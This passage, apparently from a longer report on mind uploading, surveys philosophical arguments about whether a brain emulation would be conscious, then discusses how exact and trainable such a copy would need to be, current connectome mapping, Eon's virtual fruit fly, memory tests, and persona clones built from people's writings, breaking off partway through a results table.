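Chalmers thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious. He points out that nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could produce experience, so this is no reason to favour neurons. His main argument is based on gradually replacing a brain with tiny devices. It has five steps when applied to the accountant.

1. *Every relevant part of the brain can have an exact stand-in.* For the same inputs, a device gives the same outputs as the neuron it replaces, and other devices do the same for anything else in the brain that matters. Someone who denies this has to hold that no device could reproduce the behaviour of some part. That would threaten the copy's ability to work as well as its experience.
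2. *Swapping the parts one by one leaves behaviour unchanged.* The rest of the brain receives the signals it would have received anyway. The accountant carries on working and, if anyone asks, says that everything feels normal. To deny this, an objector must say that the stand-ins weren't exact after all or that the swapping itself does damage.
3. *Experience doesn't vanish all at once.* If it did, a single device would make the difference between a full inner life and none. But engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones. Either experience would fade over the ten, or one of them would abolish it, and they could divide that one too. The objector ends up claiming that all the accountant's experience depended on a tiny piece of one neuron.
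4. *Experience doesn't fade gradually.* If it did, the accountant might at some stage see only in black and white, while still picking out the red figures on a page and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. The price of denying this step is that a conscious person who reasons perfectly well could be hugely mistaken about their own experience.
5. *So experience lasts until no neurons are left.* The finished system is a full upload, and it is conscious.

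Chalmers thinks a similar argument shows that the upload would have the same kinds of experience as the original. He concludes that consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects. In his view, a simulation of a conscious mind would therefore be conscious, just as a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on more than that pattern.

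Steps 3 and 4 rest on what seems plausible, and Chalmers doesn't claim to prove them. Step 4 looks weaker, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind through damage to the visual cortex, for example, insist that they can still see. But they also walk into furniture, which the accountant would never do, so the fading case is much stranger than any known illness. Fading would also be impossible to detect, because exact stand-ins guarantee that the accountant will say "nothing has changed" whether or not it has. Chalmers expects that friends and relatives with partly replaced brains would convince most people. He is probably right, but their reassurances would be poor evidence for the same reason.

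### The man who turns the valves

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and passes other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

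Besides a rulebook for answering questions, Searle considered a case more like an upload, in which a program reproduces every synaptic firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In place of the room, he imagines a man opening and shutting valves in a network of water pipes, which has one connection for each synapse. The man follows the program, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand the answers, because the model reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

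The obvious reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the system and follow its rules in his head, and he still wouldn't know a word of Chinese. A functionalist can say that his head would then contain a second mind that does know Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the supposed second mind has only rules for shuffling symbols.

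The example of the man and his pipes leaves out the scale of the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a man turning one valve a second would need about three million years to turn each one once. Few people have reliable intuitions about a system that large. No single neuron understands Chinese either, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence that the whole system doesn't understand it. These points weaken Searle's argument, but they give no positive reason to think the pipes understand.

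Searle accepts that an artificial mind is possible. "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects," he writes, and he allows that a different chemistry from ours might produce a mind. So he could accept the accountant's mind in an artificial brain of the right kind, but not in a program that would run equally well on any computer.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, offers a newer argument that computation can't produce experience. A chip's physical states vary continuously, and Lerchner argues that they count as symbols only because someone who already has experiences has divided them into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious, but thinks a conscious machine would get its experience from its physical makeup, not its program. *The Projective Consciousness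 Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* defends the opposite view, that brains and computers really compute because of their causal organisation, however anyone interprets them. A payroll program left running after everyone had died would presumably still add up the wages, though Lerchner could answer that only its voltages would keep changing.

### Theories that tie experience to hardware

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the accountant's copy would do the accounts but experience nothing if it ran on a conventional computer. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts, through their physical effects on one another, form a whole that does more than the parts do separately. This degree, called Φ (phi), depends on the hardware, whatever software is running. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly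 affects only a few others, so the machine breaks up into fragments with hardly any Φ, even while it runs a flawless emulation of a brain. A copy on brain-like chips, whose physical connections matched those between neurons, might be conscious.

The theory therefore gives different answers for two stages of Chalmers's procedure. Experience could survive as long as each device sat where its neuron had been and had the same physical effects on its neighbours. It would end once radio links had moved the processing to a conventional computer, although the accountant would say that nothing had happened. Defenders of the theory accept this, and they have accepted stranger implications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that a big enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, would have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi agreed that it would be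 conscious. Many critics take that as a refutation of the theory. Confidence in its clear conclusion about uploads should therefore depend on how believable the theory is.

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Life need not be carbon-based, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Part of his case is that a digital computer performs steps in a fixed order, and the time each step takes does not affect the result. Timing does matter in a brain, and continuous electromagnetic fields and diffusing chemicals may matter too. A computer can approximate these processes, but just as a simulated stomach does not digest food, someone who thinks experience depends on the processes themselves has no reason to expect a simulation of them to produce it.

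Seth also warns that people readily credit machines with consciousness because they treat language as the mark of a human mind. The warning applies better to chatbots than to uploads. An upload would talk like a person because engineers had copied the causes of a person's talk. That is at least some reason to take the upload seriously, though the engineers might still have missed the causes of experience.

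Ned Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the mechanism that carries out a computation. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he distinguishes a role, such as adding two numbers, from the mechanism that performs it, such as relays or gears. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably is reasoning. Consciousness may be more like freezing, which a computer can simulate without making any ice. Block doesn't think the mechanism has to be made of a particular material, and he allows that neurons might work with different ions. If he is right, the copy could have real intelligence and no experience, though he calls his view only "equally plausible" and doesn't claim strong evidence for it.

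Functionalists ask what the biological mechanism is supposed to contribute. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block's 2025 paper considers chemical signalling between neurons but concedes that electrical connections can perform some of the same functions, such as inhibiting other neurons. The blog's author argues that if the chemistry affects behaviour through known routes, a substitute with the same effects should work as well, and that if it works through some other route, someone needs to find it. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated regulation of a body differs physically from the real thing, but denies that this difference alone makes biology necessary. Carroll replies to the rainstorm example that an accurately simulated person standing in the simulated rain would say they were getting wet.

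That person would say the same things on either view, so their words can't show which view is right. Asking for a mechanism is fair, but functionalists can't yet explain how a computation produces experience either.

Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, raises a different kind of objection in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*. Wang holds that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in one particular physical system, so copying a pattern can't transfer it. If the upload were conscious anyway, that consciousness would belong to the upload, not the original. The original person would then not live on through the upload, but the upload would still have a mind of its own.

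### Cells and planks

In *The Cyborg Myth*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026) accuses defenders of gradual replacement of an "abstraction fallacy", mistaking an abstract description for the thing it describes. (Lerchner uses the same name for a separate argument.) Jaeger compares the procedure to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its rotten planks one at a time. A new plank can do everything the old one did because a plank has a fixed job, but a neuron keeps rebuilding itself, and its behaviour depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it. He argues that nobody can list in advance everything a neuron might do, so nobody can know that a device replacing it would do the same.

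Jaeger says the argument assumes neurons contribute to the mind only through their electrical impulses. That is unfair to Chalmers, who includes non-neural parts and parts of neurons wherever they matter. But Chalmers does assume that exact stand-ins are possible, and Jaeger's doubts, which amount to rejecting step 1, are a good reason to question that assumption.

Jaeger also gives a reason why the stand-ins might be impossible in principle. A cell's proteins fold correctly only in the right chemical conditions. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions with pumps that are themselves folded proteins. Each process depends on the others, and the cell as a whole keeps producing the rules by which it works, whereas a computer gets its basic rules from outside. Jaeger concludes, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that no simulation can capture everything a living system might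 do.

Even if that is true, a simulation might still be able to do accounts, and the behaviour it misses might have nothing to do with experience. Jaeger challenges his opponents to carry out the swaps and prove him wrong. If the accountant began to act strangely, the experiment could prove him right about the devices, but if the accountant carried on as before, the result wouldn't show whether any experience remained.

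### Belief, feeling and the wish to work

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum divides the mind differently. A belief seems to be whatever does a belief's job: perception causes it, it serves as a premise in reasoning, and it combines with desires to produce action. If a copy has a state that does all this, it is hard to see what else it would need in order to believe that a tax return is due in April. But seeing something as green doesn't seem to consist of doing a job, so the copy might have all the accountant's beliefs and lack the accountant's experiences.

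What engineers have to copy then depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Mandelbaum compares three.

- According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about that state. Chips could presumably do this kind of monitoring.
- According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its information is available to many other processes, such as speech and planning. Chips could do this too.
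- According to the biological theory, consciousness requires the brain's particular machinery, perhaps its constant conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Copying the functions wouldn't be enough.

Block supports the biological theory with an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a cue then indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could retrieve only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. Other researchers object that people may have seen most of the letters only vaguely until the cue directed their attention, in which case the experiment doesn't rule out the functional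 theories.

Mandelbaum also points out that a wiring diagram omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or sleepy very quickly, probably without altering any connections. A copy with exactly the accountant's wiring might therefore be sluggish even if the accountant is energetic. A functionalist can still say that the functions that matter lie below the level of whole neurons, but then the engineers have much more to measure.

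Whether the copy has feelings could affect its work. Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something involves feeling a certain way. If so, a copy without feelings would want nothing, and even a billion such copies would not help with a problem, because none would have a reason to start. They might not even have beliefs, if part of a belief's function is to combine with desires. Mandelbaum grants that calculators get things done without motives, but only because motivated people design and use them. Engineers might therefore have to design goals for the copies, which uploading was supposed to make unnecessary.

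The argument is most convincing about a copy that leaves out the chemistry. Some patients with damage deep in the brain can answer questions and solve problems when someone prompts them, but may sit for hours doing nothing if left alone. A copy in that condition could check an invoice it was given, but it wouldn't notice that a client had gone quiet and call to ask for the missing receipts.

A copy that had the chemistry but not the feelings would still do its job, because everything that moves the accountant to act would have a counterpart in the copy. Its simulated dopamine would still affect its simulated neurons, and it would start work on time, argue for a pay rise and appear to dread the end of the tax year. Mandelbaum could still deny that it really wanted or dreaded anything.

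### What 67 experts thought

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

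One question was how likely it is that such systems are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent, and the most common was 100. Another question was about particular kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Median probability that some could have experience, in principle | Median probability that the first digital mind will be of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
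| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |

The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine learning to produce such a system first. Their median estimate of the probability that anyone will ever create a digital mind was 73 per cent.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. A 2020 survey they cite suggests less agreement among philosophers of mind. Functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view, but only 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. A larger survey of 582 AI researchers in 2024, described in *AI and Consciousness*, found that they also took the prospect of conscious AI seriously. None of these figures is a probability that a copied accountant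 would be conscious. The 88 per cent covers simulations of animal brains as well as human ones, and it concerns whether any of them could have experience, not whether that experience would resemble the original's.

### Four possible results

Ability and experience could each survive copying or fail to. The names below are for an emulation.

| | Experience kept | Experience lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability kept** | Natural general intelligence in a machine, with a mind in the full sense | Natural general intelligence without experience, if ability and human organisation are enough; for Searle, only a simulation of intelligence. Philosophers call such a being a zombie |
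| **Ability lost** | An impaired mind: conscious, but no longer generally intelligent | A failed emulation, with neither general intelligence nor a mind |

Testing the copy's work would show how capable it is, but not whether it has a mind. An early emulation that couldn't speak or add might be in pain, or it might just be a broken program.

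## How exact the copy must be to do a person's work

An accounting firm that wants a copy of its best accountant might need a working generic human brain, a skilled worker, a particular person, or that person as they might be after ten more years in the job. Each depends on different details of the brain, so engineers could succeed at one and fail at the others.

A generic brain would have typical human wiring but no education, so like Turing's child machine, it would have to be taught tax law before it could work as an accountant. A copy meant to do a particular accountant's job would need that person's knowledge and judgment, but the firm might accept one without personal memories, such as those of the accountant's wedding. The accountant's spouse would want the particular person, including those memories. If the spouse also wanted to grow old with the copy, it would have to keep changing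 in ways the accountant might have changed.

| Target | What the wiring has to contain | How long learning has to work | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic working brain | Typical human connections | For years, because it starts without an education | Any stable one |
| A skilled worker | The skill and the knowledge behind it | For days at least, and for years if the job changes | The traits the job relies on, such as patience |
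| A particular person | The skill, the knowledge and the private memories | Long enough to carry on that person's life | That person's |
| That person over years | The same as for a particular person | For years, much as it would in that person | That person's, changing as it might have changed |

These targets are hard to rank by how exact the copy must be. The generic brain can have the least exact wiring, but it depends heavily on learning because it starts untrained. The skilled worker's copy is already trained, so it might do some useful work even if it learned badly.

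### An emulation that cannot learn

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on two sets of scales. One set covers what a model does.

- *Behaviour* runs from none, through simple responses and feedback loops, to complex behaviour.
- *Personality* runs from no traits, through basic and scattered ones, to a complete profile.
- *Range of situations* runs from no behaviour, through correct behaviour in familiar conditions, to correct behaviour in unfamiliar ones.
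- *Learning horizon* runs from no learning to learning over seconds, days and finally years.

The other set covers biology: the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, the chemical systems that adjust neurons, and the precision of timing. The plasticity scale runs from a completely static network to one that grows new connections and prunes old ones.

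A model can score well on one scale and badly on another, so the minimum for calling it an emulation matters. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report. It must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types, use at least point neurons (which treat each cell as a single unit without branches), and run at the timescale of nerve impulses. Plasticity has its own scale but isn't one of the five requirements.

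The project's leader, Schons, uses a stricter standard elsewhere. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models that include the full growth and pruning of connections. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, and adds that no existing model has all the necessary components. The looser definition is reasonable for a neuroscientist studying how a fly tastes sugar, but it is a poor guide for an employer who needs to know whether a copy can do a person's work.

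Suppose engineers build a model of the accountant's brain that meets all five requirements, and they leave every connection exactly as they found it in the scan. In a living brain, activity and connections each change by a rule:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), w(t)),

w(t+1) = w(t) + h(x(t), w(t), m(t)).

- x is the brain's current activity, and I is the input from the senses.
- w is the set of connection strengths, with zero for neurons that don't connect.
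- m stands for chemical signals, such as dopamine, that affect whether an experience leaves a lasting trace.
- f is the rule for signalling, and h is the learning rule.

In the frozen copy, h is always zero, so w never changes. The copy keeps the twenty years of tax law stored in w. But when a client rings at nine with a new address, the call can affect only x. The copy can hold the address in mind for a while, as a person does by repeating it, but the next few calls will displace it. When the client rings back at noon, the copy has no record of the earlier conversation. It also wouldn't retain anything from a month of training on new software.

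A copy with entirely frozen connections would be less able to learn than a person with ordinary amnesia. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. Over several days he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. He could learn this skill because parts of his brain were still changing, which couldn't happen in the frozen copy.

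The copy could keep a notebook. Language models do a lot of useful work in a similar way, referring back to stored text while their connection strengths normally stay fixed during use. But a language model can draw on a long document all at once, while the copy would have to reread its notes with the accountant's working memory. By the end of a thick client file, it would have forgotten the beginning. It might manage jobs that take a few minutes and need no memory of the day before, such as spotting a suspicious invoice. It couldn't run a client's affairs, though it would qualify as an emulation.

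### From milliseconds to weeks

Engineers can't fix this by adding a single learning process at the end, because the brain changes on several timescales.

| Timescale | What happens in the brain | What a copy would lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons send and receive signals | Any behaviour at all |
| A fraction of a second to several seconds | Synapses briefly become stronger or weaker after use | Some of the timing and short-lived context that thinking relies on |
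| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength in ways that last | A memory of this morning's call |
| Days and longer | Neurons grow new connections and lose old ones | Probably much of a newly learned trade |

Neuroscientists understand signalling best. They have had good equations for the nerve impulse since the 1950s and can check them against recordings from living cells. Lasting changes in the brain involve much more chemistry, including making new proteins.

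Some of that chemistry matters only while a memory is forming. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) explain in *What are memories made of?* that blocking protein production during training or shortly afterwards disrupts the new memory, but blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall. A copy could therefore know everything the accountant knew on the day of the scan but be unable to learn anything new, if its makers left out chemistry that the old memories no longer need.

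The learning rules are also hard to observe. A scan detailed enough to show every synapse destroys the tissue, so it captures each synapse only once. Working out the rules from such scans is a bit like working out the rules of chess from one photograph of each of a million games. Researchers can watch neurons change in a dish, but the cells may behave differently there than in a brain.

People's synapses are made of nearly the same proteins, so their learning rules are probably similar. Researchers might work out most of the rules once and reuse them for every copy, taking only the wiring from the accountant's own brain. Some settings would still differ from person to person, because genes, hormones, stress and sleep all affect how well somebody learns.

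If the rules were nearly right, the effect might resemble years of taking a drug. Someone on a benzodiazepine such as diazepam can hold a conversation and recognise friends but form new memories poorly. Some antidepressants change how strongly people react to emotional events. A copy with slightly wrong rules might still be recognisable as the accountant but have flatter moods, a worse memory for clients and, eventually, different habits. Unlike a patient, who can often stop taking a drug, the copy would stay that way until engineers found the mistake.

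Errors in learning can also compound. Suppose the copy's learning rule strengthens a connection by an extra 1 per cent each working day, and nothing corrects it. After 250 working days, the connection is about twelve times as strong as it should be. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such changes, so a good copy should accumulate much less error, provided the engineers have copied those mechanisms too. If they haven't, the copy could end up in a state that no living brain ever reaches, and experience with drugs wouldn't help predict what happens next.

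Nobody has run a detailed model of a human brain for long enough to find out. The comparison with drugs is a guess based on the sound observation that small chemical changes can affect memory and mood while leaving speech and reasoning mostly intact. The firm's week-long trial might therefore miss a fault that takes a year to show. Restarting the copy from its original file every Monday would prevent the fault from building up, but the copy's knowledge would go out of date, as MMAcevedo's does in "Lena".

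### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

The accountant's existing knowledge has to come from a map of the accountant's own brain, and complete maps exist only for tiny animals. Schons counts eleven complete brain wiring diagrams, nine of worms and two of fruit flies. One fly diagram covers a female brain, and the other covers a male brain and nerve cord.

These small brains show why it matters whether a copy is meant to model a typical animal or a particular one. In worms of the same age and sex, up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ from one animal to the next, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A model of a generic worm could use either animal's wiring, but a model of a particular worm would need that worm's own. Their report also describes a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish larva's brainstem, which correctly predicted how strongly neurons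 in 20 other larvae respond to the position of the eye. Functions that every member of a species shares seem to tolerate a good deal of variation in the wiring, but a worker's knowledge of a particular client's accounts may require a closer copy.

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains in fine detail. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. The largest human sample at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but fully proofread only 104 neurons, about one for every 830 million in a human brain.

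Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of the brain as both 0.00007 per cent and 0.000001 per cent. They put the volume of a human brain at 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, which makes the share between 0.00007 and 0.0001 per cent, or roughly one part in a million. The lower figure would require a brain of 100 litres, so it is probably the fraction 0.000001 with a per cent sign added by mistake.

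Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. Schons puts the current cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

In the essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects costs to fall much more steeply, and thinks mapping a whole mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, at least 700 times less than the current cost. The estimate relies on three advances: a polymer that swells brain tissue so that light microscopes can resolve its connections, protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours, and software that proofreads the traced neurons. All three would have to work together on a scale that nobody has tried.

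Recordings of living brains are further behind. Researchers have recorded activity in about half of a worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's. Most recordings capture 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch every nerve impulse, and last for minutes or hours. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies this shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle to better models, rather than hardware or algorithms.

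Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. Researchers therefore hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, then use the same method on larger brains. A working copy of an accountant would depend on that method holding for a brain with more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

A model can also have the right number of neurons and still not reproduce the person. The Asimov Press essay describes how researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 for about five minutes of biological time. They estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of a researcher's own brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The scan was far too coarse to show individual synapses, so it couldn't have captured what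 that person knew.

### Eon's fruit fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026) says in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the virtual fly has "91% behavior accuracy", but doesn't explain how Eon measured it. The brain model uses only the map of connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a simple equation for when a neuron fires.

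Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds.

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar or dust, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. Signals spread through a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.
3. Software reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". A real fly has more than a thousand of these neurons.
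4. Controllers that engineers have already trained to imitate a fly move the virtual body, which changes what the fly senses.

In the resulting video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Much of this skill comes from the controllers. The article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses around 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon's model includes none of them. Replacing the brain model with a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly objects that the body model can turn even random signals into something that looks like a fly's behaviour.

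Eon concedes much of this. In its technical account, the company describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" because that activity hardly affects what the fly does. Engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Plasticity and learning are largely missing, and the company says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Andregg also acknowledges in the announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories.

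The brain model is better evidence than the video. Philip Shiu, who later helped build the virtual fly, published it with colleagues in 2024. Even without a body, the model could predict which neurons respond to certain sensations and identify the pathways behind feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such simple simulated neurons, and it supports the idea that wiring alone provides much of what a generic brain needs. But flies don't have to learn to groom. The wiring came from one fly, and because nobody knows what that fly had learned, we can't check whether the model preserves it.

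Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that any model using real wiring would then count as a partial upload, and the word would lose its meaning. Rating each feature of a copy on its own scale avoids this dispute. Eon's fly scores well for its connections and share of neurons, poorly for its range of behaviour, and at or near the bottom for learning. A model of an accountant's brain with similar scores would, like the frozen employee, forget the morning's calls.

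In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported an estimate that full emulations of zebrafish and fruit fly brains could arrive in three to eight years. It expects emulating a human brain to take a few decades.

### Memories in a preserved brain

A scan of the accountant's brain can recover old skills only if the brain stores them in its structure. There is good reason to think it does, at least in large part. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that brain activity stops, yet the patients' long-term memories survive. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memory, but that conclusive proof is still missing.

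Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Of these, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in finer molecular detail. They agreed much less about what a scan would need to show. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which an ordinary wiring diagram doesn't include.

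The survey then asked about a brain that technicians had preserved perfectly, using chemicals that fix its structure before cooling.

| Question about the preserved brain | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Does it retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone make an emulation that reproduces the original's memory-based behaviour, using brain recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
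| Could someone do so with recordings from that same brain, made while it was alive? | 62% |

The answers behind the 41 per cent figure cluster around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The rise from 40 to 62 per cent suggests that anyone planning to copy the accountant should record as much of the accountant's brain activity as possible before scanning the brain.

These are opinions, and only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the other neuroscientists responded to the invitation. Some respondents described their answers as wild speculation. The survey also didn't separate memories of events from learned skills. That distinction is crucial for copying a worker, because the firm needs the copy to know how to do an audit but not necessarily to remember past events.

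Doctors were less optimistic. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American physicians about a patient whose brain structure was intact down to the synapses. The physicians estimated the probability that the brain still held enough information for the patient to be revived one day. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, a summary of the results, gives the median estimate as 25 per cent. Asked how plausible revival was, 27.9 per cent of the physicians called it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

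The doctors' figure isn't directly comparable with the neuroscientists', because revival requires more than decoding a few memories. Most doctors also have no special knowledge of how brains store information. The summary's author openly wants preservation to work, and has published the questions and data so others can check them.

The neuroscientists' median dates for the first emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The estimate that the Allen Institute reported would put a complete fly emulation at least ten years before the survey's median date for a worm, even though a fly has hundreds of times as many neurons. The survey is more than a year older, but much of the gap may come from its stricter definition, which required that nobody could tell the emulation's behaviour from the original's.

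### Testing a copy

The ZAPBench benchmark tests how well brain models predict recordings kept out of their training. Its data cover more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, recorded for about two hours during nine different tasks, one of which was kept out of training entirely. One model predicted the next moment of that task fairly well but did worse further ahead, and training it on two other fish didn't help.

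The best models of worms predict brain activity for about 20 seconds. Results from these models suggest that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms instead of the 284 used. The models learn from past activity and contain no map of the brain, so a model can predict activity well without being an emulation.

A test that interferes with the system is harder to pass by imitation. If researchers switch on one neuron, the same neurons should respond in the animal and in the model. One team switched on neurons in living worms and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where the wiring suggested, partly because some chemicals travel between neurons outside the synapses. A model that used only the wiring would get those cases wrong.

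Nobody could do this for every neuron in an accountant, but cruder versions are possible. Before the scan, the accountant could do the same set of accounts after a good night's sleep, after a sleepless night and after three cups of coffee. The copy's work should get better or worse in the same ways when those conditions are simulated. The accountant could also repeat some of the tasks a month later, to show how much difference to allow between the copy's work and the original's.

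A firm would probably care most about whether the copy can keep a new skill. It could teach the copy unfamiliar accounting software on Monday, take away any notes, and test it on Friday and again after six months. It should also check that the copy hasn't become worse at its old work. The frozen copy would fail by Tuesday. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might pass on Friday but fail after six months, so the firm needs both tests. Starting with animals would also be sensible, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest with their trained snail.

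Checking whether a copy has a person's private memories tests whether it is that person. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), five experts discuss how to read a "nontrivial" memory from the wiring of an animal's brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give a password and a route through a maze as examples of such memories.

To test the copy's memory, the accountant could memorise a random ten-digit number some weeks before the scan, so that it had time to become a long-term memory. The accountant would have to tell nobody and never write the number down, because otherwise a program that had only read the accountant's emails and notes might recite it too. A copy would have only one chance in ten billion of guessing the number. Reciting it wouldn't prove that the rest of the accountant's memories had survived, and a copy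 that had forgotten it might still be excellent at tax.

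## Copies made from what a person has said and written

The only copies of particular people that exist today are made from what those people have said and written. For example, a firm can give a language model its best accountant's emails and ask it to reply as the accountant would. *Who are you?* (2026) calls such copies clones or digital twins, meaning AI agents that impersonate specific individuals. They are simulations rather than emulations because their makers never examine the person's brain.

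### How to build one

The simplest method requires no training.

1. Researchers collect material from the person, such as an interview, survey answers or old messages.
2. They choose some test questions and remove anything from the material that gives the answers away.
3. They put the material into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to imitate this person.
4. The model answers the test questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's own.

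The model is the same for everyone, and only the prompt changes. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples to change its connection strengths.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that turns a colleague's chat logs, documents and emails into two files. One covers how the colleague works, such as what they check first when reviewing code, and the other covers how they talk and deal with people. An AI agent can load either file or both. If a co-worker objects that "he would not say that", the software records the correction, and users can go back to an earlier version if the change makes things worse. The copied colleague is therefore a set of written instructions that anyone can read and edit. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it reproduces the person or improves anybody's work.

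### A thousand people and their second answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known test in a paper originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since rerun the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

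The second round was needed because people don't always repeat their answers. Participants gave the same survey answer both times in only 79.5 per cent of cases, so it would be unfair to expect a copy to match them every time. The normalised score is the copy's accuracy divided by 79.5 per cent. The original 2024 version reported this score as 85 per cent.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy on the survey | Normalised |
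|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
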